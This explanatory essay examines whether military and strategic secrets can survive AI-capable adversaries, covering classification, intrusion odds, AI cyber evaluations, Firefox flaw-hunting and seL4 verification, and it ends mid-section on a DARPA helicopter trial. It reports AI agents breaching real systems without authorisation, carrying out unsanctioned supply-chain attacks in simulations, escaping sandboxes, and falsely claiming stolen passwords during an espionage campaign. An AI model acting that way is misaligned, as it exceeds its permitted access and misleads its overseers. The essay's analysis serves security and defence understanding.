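# Can secrecy protect military or strategic information from a highly capable AI adversary?

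## What has to be kept secret, and from whom

Military secrecy means withholding information from states and armed groups that could use it against its holder. Governments keep secret their war plans, weapon designs, codes, the names of informants and the locations of their forces. Most of this information is now stored on computers or passes through them, and AI systems have become very good at finding mistakes in those computers' software. They have also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that hides messages. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with former officials and laboratory directors, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI will shorten how long states can keep their secrets.

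Secrecy is best measured in time, because few secrets have to last forever. The secret lifetime of a piece of information, L, is how long it must stay hidden to serve its purpose. Secrecy succeeds if the time an adversary needs to learn the secret, T, is longer than L. An attack that takes a month would be disastrous for a weapon design that must stay secret for years, but harmless to a patrol route that changes within days.

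### Four kinds of secret

Stored records are the files a state keeps, such as plans, intelligence reports, test results and lists of agents, and they accumulate. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first nuclear weapons, has accumulated millions of weapon-related documents over eight decades. The laboratory now has an AI tool for searching classified documents. A stored record usually has a lifetime of years to decades.

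Messages in transit are the orders and reports that pass between headquarters, units, ships and embassies. How long a message must stay secret depends on its content. An order to move tonight is useless to an enemy next week, while a cable that identifies an informant can get that person killed twenty years later. The encryption has to hold for that whole period, because an interceptor can store a message it can't yet read and wait for a better method. NIST, the American standards institute, warns of this practice, which it calls "harvest now, decrypt later".

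Secrets about the positions and intentions of forces need to be kept for the shortest time. A patrol route matters for days, and the date of an attack matters until the attack begins. But the method of hiding forces has to keep working long after any one position has stopped mattering. The United States plans to keep its new Columbia-class missile submarines in service until late in this century, and their value as a deterrent will depend throughout on their being hard to find.

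Technical knowledge includes weapon designs, materials and code-breaking methods, and its lifetime is commonly measured in decades. Unlike a war plan, it concerns the physical world or mathematics, so a clever outsider can discover it independently. Pruet and colleagues call such things "technological secrets" and contrast them with "social secrets", such as what ministers said to one another about a war plan. Their example of a technological secret is public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to exchange secret messages. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered it and kept it secret for years before the idea appeared in the open literature.

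American rules give a rough scale for these lifetimes. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the official who first classifies information sets a date or event for its protection to end. An official who cannot name an earlier date uses ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Records of permanent historical value lose their protection automatically after 25 years unless the agency head exempts them. The grounds for exemption include war plans still in effect, code systems and state-of-the-art weapon technology. The usual limit for exempt records is 50 years, but the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years, or longer if a panel approves. Pruet and colleagues describe the protection for the design details of such weapons as indefinite. Officials choose many of these dates when a document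 is new, so they are guessing how long it will need to stay secret.

### How states protect them

Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that classifying information means giving it a label such as "Secret" and restricting who may see it. Classification has never guaranteed complete safety. Telling nobody would be safer, but a government can seldom use information that only one person knows, which is why, according to Quist, classification systems exist.

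The United States classifies information at three levels, according to the harm that officials expect from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To read a file, a person needs a clearance for its level, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. If a secret faces an exceptional threat, senior officials can create a compartment, which is open only to a small number of people who need the information. One type of compartment is called a "special access program".

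A classified network is a government computer network for secret information that is kept separate from the public internet. The US government counts such networks among its "national security systems", which SecurityWeek's *White House Issues Memo to Bolster NSS Cybersecurity* describes as the country's most sensitive computers. American agencies run separate systems for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret compartmented material. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) puts the director of the National Security Agency, the American agency for codes and interception, in charge of their cryptography. The director also sets the requirements for "cross-domain solutions", the controlled gateways that pass approved data between levels. An air gap means that a protected computer has no network connection to the outside. Data still has to get in, and *The Impact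 of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that classified networks have more safeguards against data going out than against data coming in.

All of these systems run on software, and the people who write software make mistakes. Some mistakes are flaws that let someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. For example, a program that opens documents might fail to check the length of a file name, so that an overlong name spills into memory that holds instructions. Someone who works out what to put in the file name to take control of the computer has written an exploit. A flaw is called a zero-day while the people responsible for the program don't know about it, because they have had no days to fix it. Hardware can have such flaws too, and the NIST glossary entry *zero day attack* covers both. Once the maker learns of the flaw, its programmers write a patch, which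 is a change to the program that removes the flaw. The patch protects only the computers that have it installed.

### Five ways out

An invented example shows how a secret can get out despite all this protection. A state has a brigade of truck-mounted missiles. In peacetime the trucks stand in a barracks whose location everyone knows. If war threatens, they are to scatter along country roads to hiding places in the forest, so that an enemy cannot destroy them in one strike. The dispersal plan is stored on a classified network, and headquarters sends it to the battalions in encrypted form. Two hundred people know it. The plan also leaves traces outside the network, because the brigade has to order fuel for the depots along its routes and its drivers practise on public roads. The plan may stay in force for years, though a truck might spend only a day or two in any one hiding place.

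The enemy could break into the network and copy the file. This is intrusion, and it usually requires an exploit, a stolen password or a device that somebody carried in. The enemy could also record the encrypted transmission and recover the text without the key, which is decryption. The two often overlap. For example, an intruder who steals the key from a computer can read the transmission without breaking the cipher.

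One of the 200 could also talk, for money, out of conviction, under pressure or through carelessness. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts that in early 2023 classified American assessments of the war in Ukraine were circulating in chat rooms on Discord, an online messaging service. That leak was discovered, but spying can go unnoticed. In 1944 the officials who wrote the internal history of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, believed that they had stopped every serious attempt at espionage. They were mistaken, as FAS's *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* relates from a page of that history that stayed classified for decades. An unnoticed loss is worse for the missile brigade than a known one, because a commander who does not know about a leak will not draw up new routes and will send the trucks to places that the enemy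 has already targeted.

An adversary can observe military movements without access to the plan, so encrypting the plan doesn't hide them. Satellites, drones and roadside cameras can record trucks leaving and track them into the trees.

An enemy can infer a secret from other information without taking the secret itself. An analyst who has the fuel orders and a year of traffic data might notice that deliveries to the same four rural depots rise before every exercise, and that heavy vehicles slow down on the same forest roads, even though no single order is secret. To guard against this, a 2009 White House order allows American officials to classify a compilation of harmless items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that AI in enemy hands is a massive risk because "we have patterns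 in the way we do operations". For technical knowledge, inference amounts to rediscovery, in which a scientist or an AI system reasons from published physics to a design that a laboratory has kept secret.

The brigade has to close all five ways because the enemy needs only one. AI may not help equally with each. An AI system that finds software flaws quickly may not help persuade a colonel to talk, and a state can respond to a better code-breaker without moving its trucks.

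### The adversary

An AI adversary is either a state or group that uses advanced AI systems to learn a secret, or an AI system that tries to learn one on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. An AI system outside human control would be a less familiar opponent. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that defence planners have a blind spot about such a system, because its motives would be unlike a government's and it might be impossible to deter or threaten.

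Much depends on how strong the adversary is. The most immediate case is a state with today's best AI systems. Governments may get these systems before anyone else does. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes an American order of June 2026 for a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government their leading models 30 days before releasing them to other organisations. A state also has satellites, intercepted radio traffic, informants and a staff to act on what the AI finds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls information security that would stop a superpower "implausible" and recommends defences against terrorists and insiders instead. However, that judgement is about AI companies, many of whose researchers would struggle to get a security clearance, so it does not settle what a military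 network can withstand.

A stronger adversary would have the same kind of system, but some generations more advanced. Nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will level off, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Cheaper and more capable systems would allow searches on a scale that no human staff could attempt. In code-breaking research, according to Generous and colleagues, a team of six mathematicians might produce one promising idea for a new attack in a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. An AI system can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most or all of the thousand may be worthless, and a low price per attempt doesn't guarantee that any will succeed. But where answers are easy to check, a state needs only one success and can pay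 for many attempts that are each very unlikely to work.

The most distant prospect is a hypothetical system that is better than all human experts at every skill relevant to secrets, including mathematics, software, interpreting photographs and handling people. It would still have to work from the information it could reach.

An argument may hold against one of these adversaries and fail against another. A network might once have been safe because few specialists had the time to study its unusual software, but a state can now use AI systems to study it. A cipher that no living mathematician can break may be secure for now and still be broken by a system that is better at mathematics than any of them. Some encryption produces output that carries no information about the message, so it protects the message from all three adversaries. Warnings also depend on the adversary. The threat that a system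 beyond all human experts could pose to the brigade's plan is weak evidence of whether the plan is safe this year.

### Three answers

Some argue that a state can no longer rely on any secret it keeps on a computer, because highly capable AI will find ways in faster than defenders can close them. Others reply that well-built systems can still protect secrets if their owners fix flaws quickly, isolate the most important information and use sound encryption. A third view is that, whichever side is right, states should depend less on secrecy by arranging their forces and weapons so that they remain safe even after an adversary learns the plan.

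## The view that secrets on computers can no longer be relied on

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that such models have changed the balance between attack and defence. Attackers need to succeed only once, Goldstein writes, while defenders have to succeed every time. Lucas Nelson, who invests in security companies, told Goldstein that AI finds flaws at an accelerating rate while repair "still moves at human speed". (Goldstein sits on the advisory board of Nelson's firm.)

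Government rules give agencies 30 days to patch a flaw, or 15 if it is critical. Defense One's *Advanced AI models bring government to 'reflection point,' CIA official says* (2026) quotes Katie Arrington, the Pentagon's chief information officer for most of 2025, telling a conference, "You don't have time like that anymore." At the same event, Dan Richard of the CIA said he was "bullish" about advanced AI models, since agencies can use them for defence too.

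On this view, every large network contains flaws that its owners don't know about, and an attacker needs only one way in. AI makes the search so easy that a determined state will find one, usually while the secret still matters. A state should therefore plan as if an enemy has read, or will read, whatever it keeps on its computers. The argument holds even if some networks stay secure, provided there is enough doubt that a commander can't count on any particular file being safe.

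### One way in

Suppose the missile brigade's dispersal plan sits on a network with 300 possible paths in, including user accounts, programs that open documents, the gateways that pass files between classification levels, and the laptops of maintenance crews. Each path has a 1% chance of being open, meaning that the enemy could use it today. Suppose also that the paths are independent, so the chance that one is open doesn't depend on whether any others are.

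Each path has a 99% chance of being closed, so the chance that all 300 are closed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance that at least one is open is about 95%. With only 69 paths, that chance is still just over one half.

If each of n paths is open with probability p, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np when np is small. Removing nine paths in ten therefore helps a defender about as much as making every path ten times safer, and either step lowers the 95% to about 26%. To reach 5% with all 300 paths still in place, the defender would have to cut the chance that each path is open to about one in 5,800.

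That calculation describes a single moment, but many secrets have to last for decades. If a network has a 5% chance of an intrusion each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one intrusion in 25 years is 72%. Keeping the 25-year risk at 5% would require a yearly risk of about 0.2%. The view is therefore most persuasive for stored records. A patrol route that matters for only three days faces very little of this accumulated risk.

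Real paths are not independent. When they share software, a break-in is less likely than a calculation that treats them as independent suggests, but the damage is wider if one happens. If all 300 paths run the same program and a single flaw would open them all, the chance that any path is open is 1%, not 95%, but that flaw would let the enemy use every path at once. If the 300 paths fall into 30 groups of ten, and each group shares one program, the chance that any path is open is about 26%.

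Paths can also depend on one another because one intrusion helps with the next. *Cybersecurity*, from the Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), describes a 2018 assessment by red teams, which are groups authorized to attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. One red team broke into a command's network, and a second team used that success to attack a different command. The two networks trusted each other because their staffs had to work together.

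A new AI model creates another kind of dependence. When a state first gets the model, the chance that the state can use a path may rise for all 300 paths together, because the model can examine them all. The 1% in the example applies to a particular attacker at a particular time, and figures from last year's attackers may be no guide to this year's.

### Many cheap attempts

The Los Alamos paper by Generous and colleagues gives an economic reason to expect those chances to rise. Its argument applies to problems that require doctoral-level expertise in several fields but whose solutions are cheap to check. The paper's examples are designing shaped charges (explosives built to focus their blast), finding new ways to detect undersea vehicles, and developing algorithms that crack codes. Because every attempt at such problems was expensive, states have traditionally hired a few excellent people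 and chosen carefully what they should try.

Suppose a thousand machine-made attempts at code-breaking cost 300 dollars, in line with the paper's figures. At 30 cents each, the million dollars for one idea from a human team would buy about 3.3 million attempts. The machine is then the better investment if each attempt is more than about one three-millionth as likely to succeed as the human idea. Generous and colleagues call the method "scientific strip-mining" and expect advantage to depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power and electricity.

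Software flaws suit this method well because an attacker can check an exploit by running it on a test machine, where it either gives control or fails. Generous and colleagues say that we cannot predict from theory what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer would discover, so they advise running the experiment before an adversary does. (An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

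The argument has some gaps. Every attempt will fail if the program has no usable flaw or if the model cannot recognise the flaws it has. Attempts by one model also tend to resemble each other, so a thousand attempts might contain only twenty different ideas. A model that overlooks a certain kind of flaw in one program will probably overlook it in the next.

An attacker can easily check an exploit only if it has a copy of the target software. Anyone can buy a commercial operating system and attack it in private for months, but a foreign state can't buy the missile brigade's planning system. Unless it steals a copy, it must try its exploits on the live network, where a failed attempt may crash a server or set off an alarm. The Los Alamos argument is therefore much stronger for the commercial software on a classified network than for the software that a military writes for itself.

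The paper, published in November 2025, reports no known AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but it adds that this should comfort nobody, because a state that made one would hide it. That is fair, but it also means that public silence isn't evidence for either side. The best evidence on intrusion comes from tests that recorded what the attackers did.

### How military networks fared before AI

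American military networks did badly in security tests years before AI models could carry out cyberattacks. For fiscal year 2018, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, drew on more than 50 assessments with military commands and services and nearly 70 tests of particular weapons and systems. The testers found that attacks requiring little skill still put missions at risk too often. They also found that later upgrades might let an attacker into some decades-old systems that were reputed to be immune to modern attacks.

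DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* reports that, the next year, red teams used stolen passwords and other credentials to move across networks and take critical information about military operations "at will". In exercises, they gave this information to the opposing side, which used it to show how badly an enemy could disrupt a mission. Defenders seldom both detected an intrusion quickly and responded effectively.

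DOT&E had already judged that complete patching was "probably unachievable", because attackers could turn most flaws into working exploits within 30 days. It advised the Pentagon to assume that intrusions were likely on every system and network. This official advice is close to the view that secrets on computers can no longer be relied on, and DOT&E gave it without citing AI.

The red teams were also weaker than the enemies they imitated. Most worked at or below the level of a moderate threat, and none could routinely attack as an advanced state would. But DOT&E noted in 2018 that red teams were having more trouble getting in and staying in. At one major command, the staff took no more than 60 days to fix every weakness the testers had identified, and the testers confirmed the repairs. DOT&E still thought potential adversaries were improving at least as fast as the defences.

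The red teams' methods and the secrecy of their detailed findings both affect how much AI should change our estimate. Red teams preferred stolen credentials to software flaws, because someone who logs in with a real password is less likely to attract attention. An AI system that finds flaws faster therefore improves a tool that attackers often didn't need, and a defender who removed every flaw would still have to deal with stolen passwords. DOT&E keeps the specifics of its findings classified, and military networks include unclassified ones, so "at will" does not measure how easily a red team could have taken the most closely held war plans. Real spies, unlike red teams, don't report what they stole to the defender, so nobody outside a foreign intelligence service knows how much they took in those years.

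### Simulated attacks by AI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well AI can carry out a complete intrusion. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to gaining full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, that an early version of Mythos was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

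A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Cooling Tower includes industrial control equipment, and no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

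With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so some of the rise from three to six could be luck. The completion of Cooling Tower makes it less likely that luck explains all of the improvement.

Unlike finding one open path among 300, completing 32 steps requires the intruder to succeed at every one, so each additional step lowers the chance of finishing. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would correspond to about a 96% chance of success at each step, and a 60% chance of finishing to about 98%. A small gain in reliability at each step would therefore double the chance of finishing. If defenders could reduce the intruder's chance at each step to 90%, the chance of completing all 32 would fall to about 3%. The real steps are not equally hard, so these figures only roughly indicate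 how sensitive the result is to reliability at each step.

An attacker can also try again. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But this assumes that failed attempts go unnoticed, which strongly favors the attacker. The networks in AISI's simulations are small, the model starts with access to them, and no staff or software defends them. The model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm on a real network. For these reasons, AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

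These attempts cost more than the Los Alamos figures for code-breaking might suggest. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* puts the price of Mythos at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so an attempt that used the whole allowance would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discount. Generous and colleagues assume an expert earns $20,000 a month, which makes 20 hours of human work cost about $2,500. At those prices the model was no cheaper than the expert. Its advantage was supply, because a state that can't hire a thousand expert intruders can run a thousand copies of the model immediately.

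AISI also tests models on a separate set of shorter hacking tasks. It measures each task's length by the time a human expert needs, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI doesn't know whether their results are the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump. The measurement is reaching its limit, because only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

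Weaker states may not have to wait long for similar abilities. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautions that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the later jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) reported similar results from a separate set of simulations. Leading AI systems, tested on several networks, could complete a significant fraction of realistic attack tasks, including getting a foothold in a network and spreading inside it. The paper still described them as "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers", but that may not reassure a military planner, since a state that can keep trying doesn't need every attempt to succeed.

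### Intrusions into real systems

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by attackers it believed were working for the Chinese state. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions, but Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work.

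This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the targets were real and had whatever defences their owners had given them. But it is weaker in that the account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and does not name the victims. Anthropic also did not claim that the attackers had reached a classified network.

The campaign also exposed a difficulty for the argument that secrets are unsafe because AI makes it easy to attempt theft. AI can make information easier to steal without making it equally easy to verify. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented publicly available information as a secret discovery. A password is easy to test, but a stolen war plan may be out of date or a deliberate fake, so someone has to judge it before a general can act on it.

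In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were training or testing entered real systems without authorisation, and no spy had ordered them to. One of the systems was an Australian government portal. In July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured.

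These cases show that current agents can get into some working systems, and may do so against their makers' wishes. They provide little evidence about classified networks, which an agent can't reach directly from the internet. Behaviour that AISI reported in September 2026 may be more relevant. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier or software that the target trusts. Such an attack could reach a classified network, because these networks also have suppliers and somebody has to bring their updates inside.

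### The June 2026 exercise

US Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. If the claim is literally true, it comes close to proving that the United States can no longer rely on secrets kept on computers, at least against an adversary starting from the same position as the testers.

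On 23 June, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account. The official confirmed that American intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and said that the model had found certain flaws within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

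These accounts differ greatly. Someone who has found a flaw still has to build an exploit, deliver it to the right machine and gain control, and even then may have reached a server that holds nothing of interest. The official's words are compatible with either deep intrusions that took longer than a few hours or a list of weaknesses that the testers never used.

The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) explains that the agencies were attacking their own networks in a red-team exercise, and that nobody has claimed an outsider got in. Some social media users took Warner's remark and falsely claimed that AI had hacked the NSA. Warner made the remark to argue that the government should require tests of advanced models before their release.

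Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, helped to spread the quotation and later regretted leaving out the caveats. According to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, he wrote that it would be "a mistake to read that literally" because the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. In a later update, available here only as quoted by a user of the discussion site Hacker News, Joshi cites a US official who says that Warner misunderstood Rudd. According to the official, the general did use the words about hours and weeks, but he was describing the testing of internal networks. This is another anonymous account, and Rudd has not publicly given his own.

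Much of what one would need to know remains secret:

- The public does not know which systems the agencies tested. "Almost all" could refer to the main networks for war plans and intelligence, or to a selection that the testers had chosen for the exercise.
- Nobody has said what access the testers started with. They may have given Mythos a user account, a connection inside the network or the source code of the programs. A foreign state would have to obtain each of those for itself.
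- It is unclear how much the people and the other tools contributed, and whether defenders were watching and free to respond.
- No official has said whether Mythos or the testers read any secret files, or whether they could have carried them out of the network unnoticed.

In Pentagon tests in 2019, red teams without AI were already taking important information from military networks, so a report that a red team with AI had broken into some classified systems would not by itself be very surprising. The new element is the speed. If work that used to take a skilled team weeks now takes hours, a state can examine many more networks with the same staff and repeat the search whenever the software changes.

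But those hours are only part of T, the time an adversary needs to learn a secret. A foreign state must first reach the network, which may have no connection to the internet. After finding a flaw, it must turn the flaw into an exploit, locate the plan among millions of other files and get a copy out. Any of these stages could take longer than the search for flaws, and public descriptions of the exercise don't give a time for any of them.

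## The view that well-built systems can still keep secrets

The American agencies that tested Mythos on their own networks found flaws to repair. People who believe that computers can still keep secrets expect such searches to become routine. A system's owner can search with the same AI an attacker would use, but earlier, and fix the flaws it finds. The owner can also build the most important software so carefully that a search finds nothing. People who hold this view accept that today's military networks may well be insecure, but think better engineering could make them secure.

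### A finite number of flaws

In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 security flaws Mythos had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now have a chance to win "decisively". Firefox is a demanding test because it has to open pages written by strangers, some of them hostile, and specialists have attacked it for years.

Mozilla argues that attackers have had an advantage because flaws take so much work to find. Programmers have long relied on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it misbehave, but fuzzing reaches some parts of a program much better than others. Skilled people find what it misses by reading the source code, but they are few and the work is slow. An attacker can spend months on one promising part of a program, while the defender doesn't have enough skilled people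 to do the same for every part. If a model reads code as well as the best people do, the defender can search the whole program. Mozilla reported that it had found no category or complexity of flaw that humans could handle and Mythos could not.

Every program has a finite number of flaws, but that is little help unless a search can find them all. Mozilla thinks one can, because Mythos found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Engineers divide Firefox into modules so that people can reason about each one, and Mozilla doubts that later models will find flaws beyond human understanding in software built this way. It concedes in a footnote that the argument could fail for programs written largely by AI, if they become too complicated for people to follow.

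Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the search works. Engineers tell the model that a particular part of the code contains a flaw. The model then writes and runs a test meant to trigger it, so Mozilla can discard guesses that nobody can reproduce. One flaw was 20 years old. Another concerned tables on web pages. Firefox stored a number in 16 bits, which can count only to 65,535, and a table with more rows overflowed the space.

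Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

### Whether the supply is running out

If the flaws are running out, later searches should find fewer. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, searched Firefox for two weeks and found 22 flaws, 14 of them high severity. Mythos then found 180 high-severity flaws in the same browser. In November, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that a new OpenAI model had found another 81, after Mozilla had worked through the findings of several generations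 of models.

The drop from 180 to 81 gives a rough estimate of how many high-severity flaws remain. Suppose Firefox began with N of them and each search finds the same share, q, of those still present. The first search finds n₁ = qN and the second finds n₂ = q(N − n₁), so N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). With n₁ = 180 and n₂ = 81, N is about 327, so about 66 flaws would remain after both searches.

That estimate is probably wrong, because the two searches used different models and different amounts of effort. Between them, Mozilla also fixed other flaws and programmers kept adding new code. Applying the same formula to the 14 flaws from Opus 4.6 and the 180 from Mythos gives an impossible total of about minus one, because Mythos was so much better that it found more flaws than its predecessor. A defender who had only the older model might have seen it find fewer and fewer flaws and concluded that Firefox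 had almost none left.

Mozilla wrote in May that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. In October, its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) still listed at least 20 high-impact flaws, six of them credited to a researcher at OpenAI. This record supports the claim that AI can remove flaws at an unprecedented rate, but it doesn't yet show a hardened program in which a better model finds nothing.

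Linux, the operating system that runs much of the world's server software, is at an earlier stage. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the same OpenAI model flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the Linux kernel and reproduced 1,726 of them. The model also helped write exploits for 948, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. Days later, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, though he added the caveat "if true".

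### Searching before the attacker

A flaw the defender misses does no harm if the attacker misses it too. Suppose a program has 300 flaws and each side's search finds 90% of them. If the two searches are independent, the defender leaves 30 flaws and the attacker finds about 27 of those. To reduce the attacker's expected finds to 0.05, the defender would have to find 99.98% of the flaws. But if the attacker runs the same model in the same way, it will tend to find the same flaws as the defender, who has already removed them. The similarity between one model's attempts limits what an attacker gains by repeating them, and it also helps a defender who has made those attempts first.

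Real searches will fall somewhere between those cases. An attacker with a better model will find flaws that the defender's model could not recognise. A state that relies on searching first therefore has to get each new generation of models at least as early as its enemies do, and install the repairs before an enemy uses the flaws.

Military software has an advantage over Firefox when its source code is private. Anyone can download Firefox's code, so attackers can search it just as Mozilla can, but normally only the owner of the missile brigade's planning system can show its code to a model. The military lacks this advantage if the contractor never handed over the code.

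Layered defences also mean that an attacker can seldom break in with a single flaw. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to get out of it. With 20 flaws of the first kind and 10 of the second, there are up to 200 pairs to use. If the defender removes 90% of each kind, at most two pairs remain, which is 99% fewer.

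A single design change can block a whole group of attacks. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, which are templates that the browser's privileged code uses for its own objects. Mozilla froze the prototypes rather than keep fixing these cases individually. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw many attempts at this kind of attack that the change had blocked.

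Sandboxes are programs too, and they have flaws. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's controlled tests, AI agents combined several flaws to break out of isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. The case for well-built systems would be much stronger if engineers could show that the layer separating programs from one another had no such flaws.

### Proving a program correct

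Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says. The best-known example for an operating system is seL4, a kernel from Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the memory and what every other program may access, so anyone who takes it over can usually read everything on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers moved everything they could, such as file systems and the software for printers and network cards, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs.

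The work starts with the specification, a description in formal logic of what each request to the kernel should do. For example, if program A tries to send a message to program B, the kernel should deliver it if A has permission and otherwise leave B's memory alone. The specification doesn't cover how the kernel's C code should do this.

The researchers then have to prove that the C code never does anything that the specification forbids. They define a relation R that matches each state a in the specification with the states c of the running code that represent it. They prove that whenever R(a, c) holds and the code can move from c to c′, the specification allows a move from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds. If R holds when the kernel starts, it therefore holds after any number of steps. Unlike testing, which can cover only some inputs, this argument covers every input, including ones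 that no attacker has thought of yet.

People wrote the proof by hand and could easily have made a mistake, so a program called Isabelle checks each line against the rules of logic. The proof covers 7,500 of the roughly 8,700 lines of C code. It is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of verified code. The project took about 25 person-years, of which about 12 went into verifying the kernel and most of the rest into building tools and methods.

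If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out flaws like the overlong file name, at least inside the kernel. A program that opens documents may still have such a flaw. Someone who exploits it can control that program and read whatever the program had permission to read, but the kernel blocks access to the rest of the computer.

The first version of the proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct, according to *seL4*, an early account of the project. (A compiler translates C into the binary instructions that a processor runs, and boot code starts the machine.) Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules and controls the flow of information between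 programs.

The proof still assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the specification is adequate. seL4 enforces whatever permissions the system's designers grant. If an engineer lets the document viewer read the dispersal plan and use the network, the kernel will correctly allow both. Some program also has to show the plan to the officers who need it, and a flaw in that program can expose the plan even if the kernel works correctly.

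Some independent evidence suggests that proofs of this kind hold up in practice. The seL4 project points to CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. Researchers tested many compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs and looks for wrong translations. They spent about six CPU-years (equivalent to one processor running for six years) testing CompCert, and by early 2011 it was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong translations.

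### The helicopter trial

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested these methods on military vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt parts of its software and used seL4 to divide its mission computer into separate partitions, so that a fault in one could not spread to the others.

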